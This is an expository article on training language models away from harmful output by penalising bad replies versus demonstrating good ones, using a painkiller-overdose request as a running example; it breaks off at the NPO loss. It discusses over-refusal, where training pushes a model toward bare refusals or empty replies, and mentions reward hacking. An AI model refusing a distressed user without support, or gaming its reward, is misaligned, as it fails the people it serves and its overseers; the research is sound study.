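# Penalising Bad Outputs versus Demonstrating Good Ones in Training Generative Models to Avoid Harmful Content

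## How a generative model is trained away from harmful output

A generative model is a program trained on a very large collection of existing material to produce new text, code or images. Such collections contain abuse, dangerous instructions and other material that developers do not want the model to reproduce, so developers add a further stage of training to make harmful outputs rarer. In that stage they can penalise bad outputs, show the model good ones, or do both. The standard method for training chat assistants does both, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes.

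A user might tell a chat assistant that everything has gone wrong and that there is a full bottle of painkillers in the bathroom, then ask how many would be dangerous. A reply that gives a number may help the user to die. Replying only "I can't help with that" gives no dangerous information, but it leaves a person who may be suicidal without support. A good reply takes the distress seriously, asks whether the user has already taken anything, and points to emergency services and a crisis line. Training that removes the harmful reply can easily produce the bare refusal, which is a separate failure.

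### Tokens, logits and the base model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers call this distribution over replies the model's policy and write the probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt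 $x$ as $\pi(y \mid x)$.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, fits the network to predict the next token of text taken mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, gave a two-sentence answer and stopped.

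In safety training, the base model is the model before that training begins. It may be a raw pretrained network or an assistant that already answers questions politely. Given the painkiller request, an assistant may already give the supportive reply some of the time, while a raw network may continue the user's message as if it were a forum post.

### Fine-tuning, rewards and the KL penalty

The simplest way to change the base model is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good replies, called demonstrations, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to make each token of each reply more probable. It minimises $-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ summed over the tokens $y_t$ of the reply, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ are the reply's earlier tokens.

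In reinforcement learning the model generates the replies itself. Each reply receives a reward, a single number, and the optimiser makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Training of this kind is on-policy, meaning that the outputs come from the model under training and not from text written elsewhere. (Usage varies. Lambert notes that people who work on preference data also apply the term to outputs from the version of the model saved just before preference training.)

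The reward has to come from somewhere. In mathematics a program can compare an answer with the known solution. No program can check in that way whether a reply to a distressed person was a good one, so developers usually ask people to compare replies. A preference pair consists of two outputs for one prompt with a label for the better one. Comparison is the usual format because annotators find it easier than giving absolute scores, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give the better output $y_w$ a higher score than the worse output $y_l$, by minimising

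$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose $y_w$.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined these pieces at OpenAI in the form that most later work starts from. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those demonstrations. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model trained on those pairs then scored the language model's replies to a further 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labelling. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

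A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a model trained hard against it can find replies that score well and read badly. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term averages $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over replies that the trained model produces, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this distance from the reference model. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) explains that the term is usually included to prevent reward hacking (a rising score without the behaviour it is meant to measure) and to preserve the model's command of language. The reference is usually the base model,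 but Ouyang and colleagues used the model they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations.

The penalty is largest where the trained model puts substantial probability on outputs that the reference model hardly ever produces. For the painkiller request, it discourages gibberish, but it also discourages the supportive reply if the reference model almost never gives it. In practice the penalty can be very small. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, set the coefficient to 0.001. Since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward. On their scale, a difference of 0.1 between two replies means that people would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A KL penalty in a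 training recipe is therefore weak evidence that the model stayed close to its starting point.

### Negative-only feedback

Negative-only feedback is a training signal that marks outputs as bad without indicating what a good output would have been. Developers produce it in three ways, which differ in what the model can learn from them.

One way is to collect bad texts and train the model to make them less probable. For the painkiller request, these might include a reply that gives the number of tablets. Unlikelihood training, for example, adds a loss term that shrinks as the probability of an unwanted token falls. The texts can come from crowdworkers, from users who click a thumbs-down button, or from a classifier run over the model's own outputs. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Cringe Loss* that the developer typically does not know which token should replace a given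 token in a bad text. A penalty on the whole text also falls on harmless tokens. In the reply about the tablets, the harm lies in the number and in the choice to supply it, while most of the other words could appear in a good answer.

Another way is to let the model answer the request and give the answer a low reward if a human or automatic judge finds it harmful. This penalises mistakes the model currently makes, whereas a fixed list of harmful texts may include some it would never have produced. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) study this penalty separately, though for mathematics rather than harmful content. They give right answers a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1, then split the training objective into two parts. One rewards right answers, which resembles supervised fine-tuning, and the other lowers the probability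 of wrong ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses both positive and negative feedback. Common algorithms also shift the rewards to average zero across a batch, so training can make a bad reply more likely if the others are worse. The feedback is strictly negative only if the developer discards the positive part.

The remaining way is to show annotators two replies and ask which is worse, as Bai and colleagues did when they asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful one. This is still a preference pair, because picking the worse of two replies also identifies the better, and the reward model's loss is the same. But the pair may not contain a good reply. Suppose one reply to the painkiller request gives the number of tablets with encouragement and the other gives it with a warning. The annotator marks the encouraging reply as worse, and training raises the score of the warning reply relative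 to it, but the data contains no example of a good reply. Adolphs and colleagues make the same point about rankings in general, where none of the ranked responses need be desirable. Whether a set of comparisons amounts to negative-only feedback thus depends on the quality of the better replies, which someone has to judge by reading them because the data format doesn't indicate it.

### Demonstrations and preference pairs

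To create a demonstration, a person writes the reply the assistant should give. It might begin, "That sounds unbearable, and I'm glad you wrote. Have you taken any of the tablets tonight? If you have, please call emergency services now, even if you feel all right." Fine-tuning on this text makes the model more likely to give this reply to this prompt and, to some extent, similar replies to similar prompts.

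The demonstration gives a complete answer but does not mark the number of tablets as forbidden, so a model could learn the warm tone and still give the number to someone who asks more calmly. The loss also weights every token equally, although the question about what the user has already taken matters far more than the choice between "unbearable" and "awful". A hospital nurse who asks about the same drug needs a factual answer, and one demonstration cannot establish which requests should get the crisis reply. That requires other demonstrations written for similar cases.

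Training on preference pairs falls between penalising bad outputs and demonstrating good ones. For the painkiller request, a pair could consist of the supportive reply above and the reply that gives the number, with the supportive one labelled as preferred. Training on the pair makes the supportive reply more probable relative to the other. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as increasing the probability of preferred answers and decreasing that of disfavoured ones. The developer can train a reward model on such pairs, or skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on them directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023. Image generators can also be trained on preferences. Lambert observes that most popular ones show users several pictures for each prompt, and that the companies use the choice as preference data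 for fine-tuning.

A preference pair does not show how good either reply is in absolute terms. The loss contains only the difference between the two scores, so two very bad replies and two excellent ones can contribute to it in exactly the same way. Some datasets record how strongly the annotator preferred one reply, on a scale with as many as eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a better-or-worse label before training.

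The label also depends on the annotators' instructions. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request might be harmful. They prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. An annotator who followed the training rule could reasonably have preferred the reply with the number in it. Even on a broad mix of mostly ordinary prompts, their annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

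### What the signals cost

It is harder to judge harm reliably than to produce penalties, since a thumbs-down takes one click and a classifier can label outputs by the million. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, including one about whether a reply encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. A flat refusal of the painkiller request might well count as a failure on that question, though it would pass a check for dangerous information alone.

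*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* says that large, high-quality sets of human comparisons are expensive and time-consuming to collect. According to Lambert, a single human preference label costs a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten, and a contract worth about half a million dollars counts as a smaller one. A label from an AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased, so a labelling model that makes a mistake about a distressed user will tend to repeat it.

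Penalties used to have a practical advantage, because a person had to write each demonstration, and recognising a bad answer is much quicker than composing a good one. That advantage is now much smaller, because stronger models write most demonstrations and, at scale, write them better than most human authors, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For the painkiller request, using a model probably saves less human work than its speed suggests. It can draft the supportive reply in seconds, but someone who knows how to talk to a person at risk still has to decide whether the draft is good.

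Price alone no longer settles which signal a developer should use, and the choice depends more on what each signal does to the model. When training makes the reply that gives a number of tablets less likely, other replies must become more likely, because the probabilities add up to one. The lost probability may go to the supportive reply, to a flat refusal, or to the same number in different words. The model may learn to handle a person in danger, or it may take an avoidance shortcut, a change that lowers the penalty by refusing, omitting or replacing the difficult content. The choice also depends on how much of the good reply the base model must already be able to produce before a penalty can bring it out.

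## What one penalty and one good example do to the model's probabilities

When a penalty lowers the probability of a harmful reply, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other reply was already most likely. A demonstration moves probability to the reply the developer chose. Both results follow from the derivative of the softmax function.

### The gradient with respect to the logits

Consider a single choice among several outputs, where output $i$ has logit $s_i$ and probability $p_i$. For one particular output $k$, the logarithm of the softmax formula is

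$$\log p_k = s_k - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The first term depends only on $s_k$. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $s_i$ is $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, which is $p_i$ again. Hence

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial s_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_k & \text{if } i = k \\ -p_i & \text{if } i \neq k \end{cases}$$

In supervised fine-tuning, a demonstration of output $k$ raises its logit by the step size times $1-p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives that output. It lowers every other logit in proportion to that output's own probability, so the logits of the most likely alternatives fall the most. If the model already gives the demonstrated output nearly all the time, $1-p_k$ is close to zero and the logits barely change.

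Penalising output $k$ does the reverse of demonstrating it: its logit falls by $1-p_k$, and the logit of every other output $i$ rises by $p_i$. Among those other outputs, the ones that were already likely get the largest logit increases, regardless of how good they are.

### One request with four possible replies

Suppose the model has four possible replies to the painkiller request: a harmful one that gives the number of tablets, a flat refusal, a supportive one that is both helpful and safe, and nonsense. Each reply has its own logit. The table shows the result of one step of size 1 against the harmful reply and, separately, one step of size 1 toward the supportive reply.

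| Reply | Probability before | Logit change from penalty | Probability after penalty | Logit change from demonstration | Probability after demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.44 | −0.60 | 0.43 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.44 | −0.30 | 0.29 |
| Helpful and safe | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.09 | +0.92 | 0.26 |
| Nonsense | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by $e$ raised to its logit change, then divided by the sum of these products. For the penalty, the four products are 0.402, 0.405, 0.087 and 0.020, which add up to 0.914. The harmful reply loses 0.16 of probability, and about 89% of that goes to the refusal. The supportive reply gains only 0.015. The refusal gains most because its logit rises more than those of the other two replies that gain probability, and because it started with a higher probability than they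 did.

For the demonstration, the products are 0.329, 0.222, 0.201 and 0.020, which total 0.772. The supportive reply's probability more than triples. Most of that gain comes from the harmful reply, which ends slightly less likely than it did after the penalty, even though nothing in the training signal marked it as bad. The refusal's probability hardly changes. Nonsense becomes a little more likely although its logit fell, because its product shrank by only 2% while the total shrank by 23%. With repeated demonstrations, the supportive reply would approach certainty and nonsense would eventually disappear.

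The two steps aren't quite comparable, because the demonstration moved the logits more than twice as far as the penalty did. The demonstrated reply was rare, so its gradient was large. Scaling the penalty up to cover the same distance gives probabilities of 0.26, 0.62, 0.10 and 0.02. The penalty is then the more efficient signal for a developer who only wants to make the harmful reply rarer. It works by making refusal the usual answer, and the supportive reply still appears only one time in ten.

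A preference pair with the supportive reply preferred to the harmful one combines both gradients. The $p_i$ terms cancel, so one step raises the supportive logit by 1, lowers the harmful logit by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probabilities become about 0.29 harmful, 0.40 refusal, 0.29 supportive and 0.03 nonsense. The preferred output in a pair always gains probability when each output has its own independent logit, but in real training it often loses probability.

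The example also treats a whole reply as one choice, but a language model chooses one token at a time. The same gradient applies at each position, given the tokens before it, so a penalty on a reply is a series of small penalties, one for each token. Much of the shift from answering to refusing can happen at the first few tokens.

### Penalising an output that was already unlikely

Suppose the developer penalises the nonsense reply instead. One step lowers its probability from 0.02 to about 0.005. The harmful reply rises from 0.60 to 0.69, while the refusal falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the supportive reply falls from 0.08 to 0.05. The nonsense reply loses only 0.015, so most of the harmful reply's gain comes from the other two. The refusal and supportive logits also rise, but the harmful logit rises more, and softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits.

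Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that, in a simple softmax classifier, penalising a label always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other label. The remaining labels tend to become less likely if they were unlikely to begin with. They call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the distribution has a sharp peak, as it usually does in a pretrained model, and when the penalised label was already unlikely.

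For a small step, the logit gradient gives the exact condition. When the developer penalises output $k$, another output $i$ loses probability if

$$p_i + p_k < \sum_j p_j^2$$

In the four-reply example, the sum on the right is 0.457. The harmful reply has $p_k = 0.60$, so penalising it raises the probability of every other reply. Penalising a reply with $p_k = 0.02$ instead lowers the probability of any reply below about 0.44, including the refusal and the supportive reply.

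This matters most when people or other models wrote the bad examples, because the model in training would rarely produce most of them. Ren and Sutherland tested this case by using DPO to train six small language models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They took 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and another 5,000 from a general instruction dataset. During training they measured the log-probability of many kinds of reply to 500 of the prompts, including the preferred and rejected replies, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences.

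Nearly all of these replies became less likely, including the preferred ones. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland tracked the token the model ranked most likely at each position of the preferred reply. The log-probability of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than supervised fine-tuning had raised that of the demonstrated replies (−130 to −90). The top-ranked tokens need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift in probability is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training.

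To remedy this, the researchers fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected replies before running DPO, so that the rejected reply no longer has a low probability when DPO penalises it. ChatGPT and Claude, acting as judges, at first slightly preferred the model without the extra fine-tuning. After four epochs of DPO, they preferred the model with it in 69% and 60% of comparisons respectively. The researchers justify the method by saying that both replies are often reasonably good. That isn't true for the painkiller request, where the method would first train the model to give the number of tablets and then rely on the penalty to undo that training.

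DPO has a partial safeguard, a factor that shrinks the update once the model clearly separates the preferred reply from the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, finds that this factor is often too weak when the rejected reply is easy to rule out. It attributes the squeezing effect to the oversized gradient from such replies.

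On-policy training gives more protection, because a model that produces nonsense one time in fifty is penalised for it at most that often. The loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse has the same property in its formula. It penalises the probability rather than its logarithm, which multiplies the gradient by $p_k$ and so weakens the push against rare tokens. The factor $1-p_k$ also weakens the push against nearly certain tokens, so the common words and grammar in a wrong answer mostly survive.

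The protection is incomplete, however. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) examine group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. They show that if the penalised token is not the model's most likely token, the most likely token gains the most probability. If it is the most likely token, the penalty can flatten the distribution. The second case applies at the start of the four-reply example, where the harmful reply is the most likely. After one penalty on that reply, the refusal becomes marginally the most likely, and any further penalty on the harmful reply raises the refusal's probability the most.

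Zhu and colleagues describe the redistribution as mild and say it preserves plausible alternatives, while Peng and colleagues object that strengthening every penalty also strengthens those on lower-ranked tokens. Both groups use the same gradient, so their disagreement is about which tokens the penalties apply to. When Peng and colleagues tracked token probabilities during training on mathematics, penalties alone slowed the concentration of probability on the top-ranked token but did not prevent it.

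They therefore increase the penalty only when the sampled token is the most probable one, and spread the reward for correct answers over a few of the most likely tokens. Both changes apply only at positions where the model is uncertain. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 43.4% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 41.7% for ordinary GRPO. Given 256 attempts, it found at least one correct answer to 80.5% of problems, compared with 76.1%. These scores reflect the two changes together, so they don't show how much the selective penalty contributed. For harmful requests, a flatter distribution would help only if the alternatives were better than the harmful reply, and the most likely alternative may well be a refusal.

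A theorem by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, covers the general case of several sampled tokens, some correct and some not. In a single update, rewarding the sampled correct tokens and penalising the sampled incorrect ones both add to the total probability of correct tokens. The tokens that nobody sampled contribute a third term, which can have either sign:

$$S_R\,\big(Q_{\text{pos}}\,U_{\text{neg}} - Q_{\text{neg}}\,U_{\text{pos}}\big)$$

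$Q_{\text{pos}}$ and $Q_{\text{neg}}$ are the total probabilities of correct and incorrect tokens. $U_{\text{pos}}$ and $U_{\text{neg}}$ are the sums of squared probabilities over the unsampled correct and incorrect tokens, so each is large when one such token dominates. $S_R$ is the probability-weighted sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, and is negative when penalties outweigh rewards. In that case, penalties do harm if a dominant bad output was not sampled. Penalising nonsense did harm this way, because the unsampled harmful reply gained the probability that the nonsense lost.

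Liu and colleagues recommend drawing many more samples per prompt, 512 instead of the 16 used in earlier training, so that the samples miss fewer of the likely tokens. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, small samples sometimes made correct tokens less likely, and very large samples prevented this. The theorem covers one step. Both the theorem and the simulation assume a reliable label for each sampled token, which is not available for harmful content.

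### When outputs share parameters

So far, training has been able to move each logit separately. In a neural network all the logits depend on the same parameters, so an update meant for one output also moves others. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one training step on example $(x_u, y_u)$ upon the model's predictions for another input $x_o$ as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

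Here $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, as derived above. $K$ measures how strongly a change at $x_u$ carries over to $x_o$, and $A$ converts the resulting logit changes into changes in log-probability. $K$ is large when the network processes the two inputs similarly. For example, training a handwritten-digit classifier on images of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9.

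Demonstrations also change the probabilities of other replies. In Ren and Sutherland's supervised fine-tuning runs, the rejected replies became slightly more likely at first and fell only later, although the model never trained on them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, measuring how training on one prompt changes the first token of the reply to another. In this way, penalising the harmful reply to the suicidal user could change what the model tells the nurse who asks about the same drug.

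Shared parameters can also make a preferred reply less likely during training on preference pairs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The gap between the preferred and rejected replies widens as intended, but the preferred reply loses probability and a third reply gains it. This is harmless if the third reply means much the same as the preferred one, but may be very harmful if it means the opposite.

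The effect appeared in a very small setting. A model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token, and was trained with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. When "No" was preferred to "Never", OLMo-1B's (1 billion parameters) probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and its probability for "Yes" rose sharply. When "Sure" was preferred to "Yes", Llama-3-8B's probability for "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", "Yes" also lost a great deal of probability, but mostly to variants of the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space.

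This happens because the model computes each token's logit by multiplying two lists of numbers, one for the prompt (the hidden embedding) and one for the token. Suppose each list has just one number, which measures how affirmative something is. "Yes" has 2, "No" has −2 and "Never" has −3. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training must increase the prompt's number. An increase of 1 changes the logit of "Never" by −3, that of "No" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2, so "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both. In real models the lists contain thousands of numbers, and Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token replies, the tokens that gain most have lists that align with the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' lists. When the preferred and rejected tokens are similar, that difference can point in a direction unrelated to what they have in common.

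For longer replies, the researchers derive a score for how similar the model's hidden embeddings are across the two replies in a pair:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

where $h^+_k$ and $h^-_{k'}$ are the embeddings at successive positions of the preferred and rejected replies, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The name stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. To test it, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with low, middling and high scores. The higher the score, the further the preferred replies fell, and at the lowest scores they became more likely. A simple count of how much the wording differed did not predict the damage.

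In their main experiment, two assistants that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote two replies to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. An automatic judge ranked refusals above answers that complied, and a reward model ranked the two replies when they were of the same kind. After DPO on these pairs, which should have increased refusals, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

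For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals. Training on such a pair penalises one refusal in favour of another, much as the earlier test penalised "Never" in favour of "No", and makes the model more likely to comply. Pairs of two compliant replies had the same effect when the researchers trained on those alone. On-policy sampling did not prevent the problem and may even have caused it, because an assistant that usually refuses will often write two refusals to the same prompt.

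Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length. This raised refusal rates above their starting level, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred reply also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The third was to run DPO on pairs from a variety of models, labelled by human raters, which made the preferred replies more likely, as intended. The models were small and date from 2024, and a refusal rate doesn't measure whether refusing was the best reply. Still, the experiment shows that training on entirely correct preference labels can make a model less safe.

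In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found the same interference in GRPO on mathematics questions. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, made a single update and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed. They then repeated this with the penalties set to zero. Under ordinary GRPO, some correct answers barely gained probability and others lost it. Many of these gained several times as much without the penalties.

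Wrong answers to the affected questions tended to be nearly right, or to reach the right result in the wrong format. Penalising such an answer also penalises the steps it shares with the correct ones. GRPO's scoring can make this worse because it divides each score by the spread of the group. If seven of eight answers are right, each right one receives a weight of about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65. The same could happen with harmful replies to the painkiller request that overlap with the supportive one. As such replies became rarer, each remaining one would receive a heavier penalty on all its tokens.

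Deng and colleagues' remedy uses the correct answers in the group to identify which tokens of a wrong answer do the most damage when penalised, and reduces the penalty on those. They report consistent improvements on mathematics for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Removing the penalties entirely lowered average performance by 1.3% on one model, and some correct answers gained less without penalties than with them. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also finds the negative half of DPO useful. On material like the training data, the positive half accounts for most of the model's movement toward its targets. On unfamiliar material, the negative half has an influence later in training, and may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

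## Training on bad outputs alone

A developer may have only bad outputs to train on, such as harmful replies that users have reported. Several losses can use them without demonstrations or preference pairs, but each needs something else to keep the model usable, which may be ordinary text, a KL term, or answers the model writes itself.

### The early losses

Negative training, a method from 2019 for dialogue models, reverses the sign of the supervised fine-tuning loss. For a bad reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, it minimises

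$$\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Later work usually calls this gradient ascent, because it climbs the loss that fine-tuning descends. Unlikelihood training, from the same year, uses a different formula for each unwanted token $c$:

$$-\log\big(1 - p(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Unlikelihood training was first used to reduce repetition, so the unwanted tokens were ones that had already appeared in the text. It was combined with the usual next-token loss on human writing, which showed the model what to write instead.

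The unlikelihood loss reaches its minimum of zero when the unwanted token has zero probability. One step of size 1 lowers that token's logit by $p$, its current probability, whereas gradient ascent lowers it by $1-p$. The same ratio, $p/(1-p)$, relates the two methods' gradients across all the logits. Unlikelihood training therefore slows down as the bad token becomes rare, but in the painkiller example most of the lost probability would still go to the refusal.

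The CRINGE loss of Adolphs and colleagues chooses a replacement. For each token of a bad text, with logit $s^-$, the training program draws another token, with logit $s^+$, from the few that the model currently ranks highest. It then minimises

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big)$$

This raises the replacement's logit and lowers the bad token's by the same amount, which shrinks once the replacement's logit is well above the other. If the four painkiller replies were single tokens, the program would draw the refusal 75% of the time and the supportive reply 20%. The program doesn't check whether the replacement is good. Adolphs and colleagues therefore also train on texts labelled as good, then have a classifier label the model's new outputs and repeat the process.

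### Why gradient ascent collapses

The loss $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ falls without limit as the bad reply's probability approaches zero. Five successive penalties on the harmful painkiller reply lower its logit by 0.40, 0.56, 0.76, 0.93 and 0.99. Its probability is then only 0.002, yet a sixth step would lower the logit by nearly 1 again. The refusal's probability has reached 0.98. The supportive reply's probability rose from 0.08 to 0.10 and then fell to 0.016, because the refusal's logit rose much faster than its own.

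*As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes penalising an output as reversing the sign of the feedback found in supervised fine-tuning. The factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the output's probability, slows the updates in supervised fine-tuning as the output becomes more likely. Under a penalty, the same factor grows as the output becomes rarer, so each fall in probability speeds up the next.

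If every logit were independent, training would only produce a model that always refuses this one request. In a real network, each step also changes parameters that the model uses for other prompts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a simple linear classifier, the gradient stays about as large as the input even after the classifier has stopped predicting a penalised label, so the parameters keep moving at a constant speed.

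They observed the effect in machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The benchmark, TOFU, contains biographies of 200 invented authors, and the model has to forget some of them. With gradient ascent alone, the model briefly behaved more like one that had never seen those biographies. That similarity then declined, the model's general usefulness fell to zero, and it produced gibberish. The task concerns invented facts, but developers have applied the same loss to harmful replies.

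### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied gradient ascent to harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. They argued that large models have enough capacity to tolerate so crude a method. But after about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent alone, the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT-1.3B also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. They therefore minimised a sum of three terms:

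$$\epsilon_1 \log \pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x) \;-\; \epsilon_2 \log \pi(y_{\text{rand}} \mid x) \;+\; \epsilon_3\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

The first term penalises the harmful answer. The second teaches the model to give an unrelated answer, $y_{\text{rand}}$, to the same harmful question. The third applies only to ordinary questions, which came from TruthfulQA, and keeps the model's predictions on them close to those of the original model. Supervised training on the ordinary answers had not preserved performance well enough.

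The table shows their results for OPT-1.3B on 200 harmful prompts from the training data and 200 new ones. The last column is the share of distinct tokens in the replies, which is low when the text is repetitive.

| Training | Harmful replies, training prompts | Harmful replies, new prompts | Distinct tokens, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0.80 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.81 |
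| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 1% | 3% | 0.10 |
| The same, with unrelated answers | 6% | 7% | 0.82 |
| The same, with a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.82 |

Yao and colleagues claim better alignment than RLHF in 2% of the computing time. This figure compares their method's running time on a single graphics processor with that of supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and reinforcement learning combined. It excludes the cost of collecting data, which they also expect to be lower because harmful answers are easier to obtain than good ones.

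The claim of better alignment is weaker. The version that clearly beat RLHF mostly produced blank space or meaningless strings, which the automatic moderation model counted as harmless. The version with unrelated answers wrote varied text, but its rates of harmful output were about the same as RLHF's. On the larger models, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B, even that version mostly repeated a single character.

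A user who asked about the painkillers might therefore receive an empty message, or a sentence about something else. Yao and colleagues accept such output because they rank stopping harm above giving help, and because negative examples contain no information about a helpful answer. To get more readable output, they replaced the unrelated answers with "I can't assist it." That variant worked as well as the blank one, but it no longer trains on bad outputs alone, because the fixed sentence demonstrates refusal.

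The loss on the harmful examples was a poor guide to when training could stop. After about 200 batches it had risen above 60, which means the model gave those exact texts almost no probability. The model still answered harmful prompts with other harmful text, because penalising a fixed text leaves other versions of the same answer available. The harmful replies stopped only after about 1,000 batches.

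The KL term on ordinary questions preserved the good behaviour that remained. The researchers also found that if the harmful and ordinary data differ in format, the model can learn to choose its response by format alone, so they matched the formats. They also took the questions for their test of ordinary usefulness from TruthfulQA, so the test does not show how the model would treat the nurse who asks about the same drug. Her question looks much more like the harmful prompts than like a general-knowledge question.

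### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues obtain a bounded loss by taking the DPO loss and deleting the preferred reply. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

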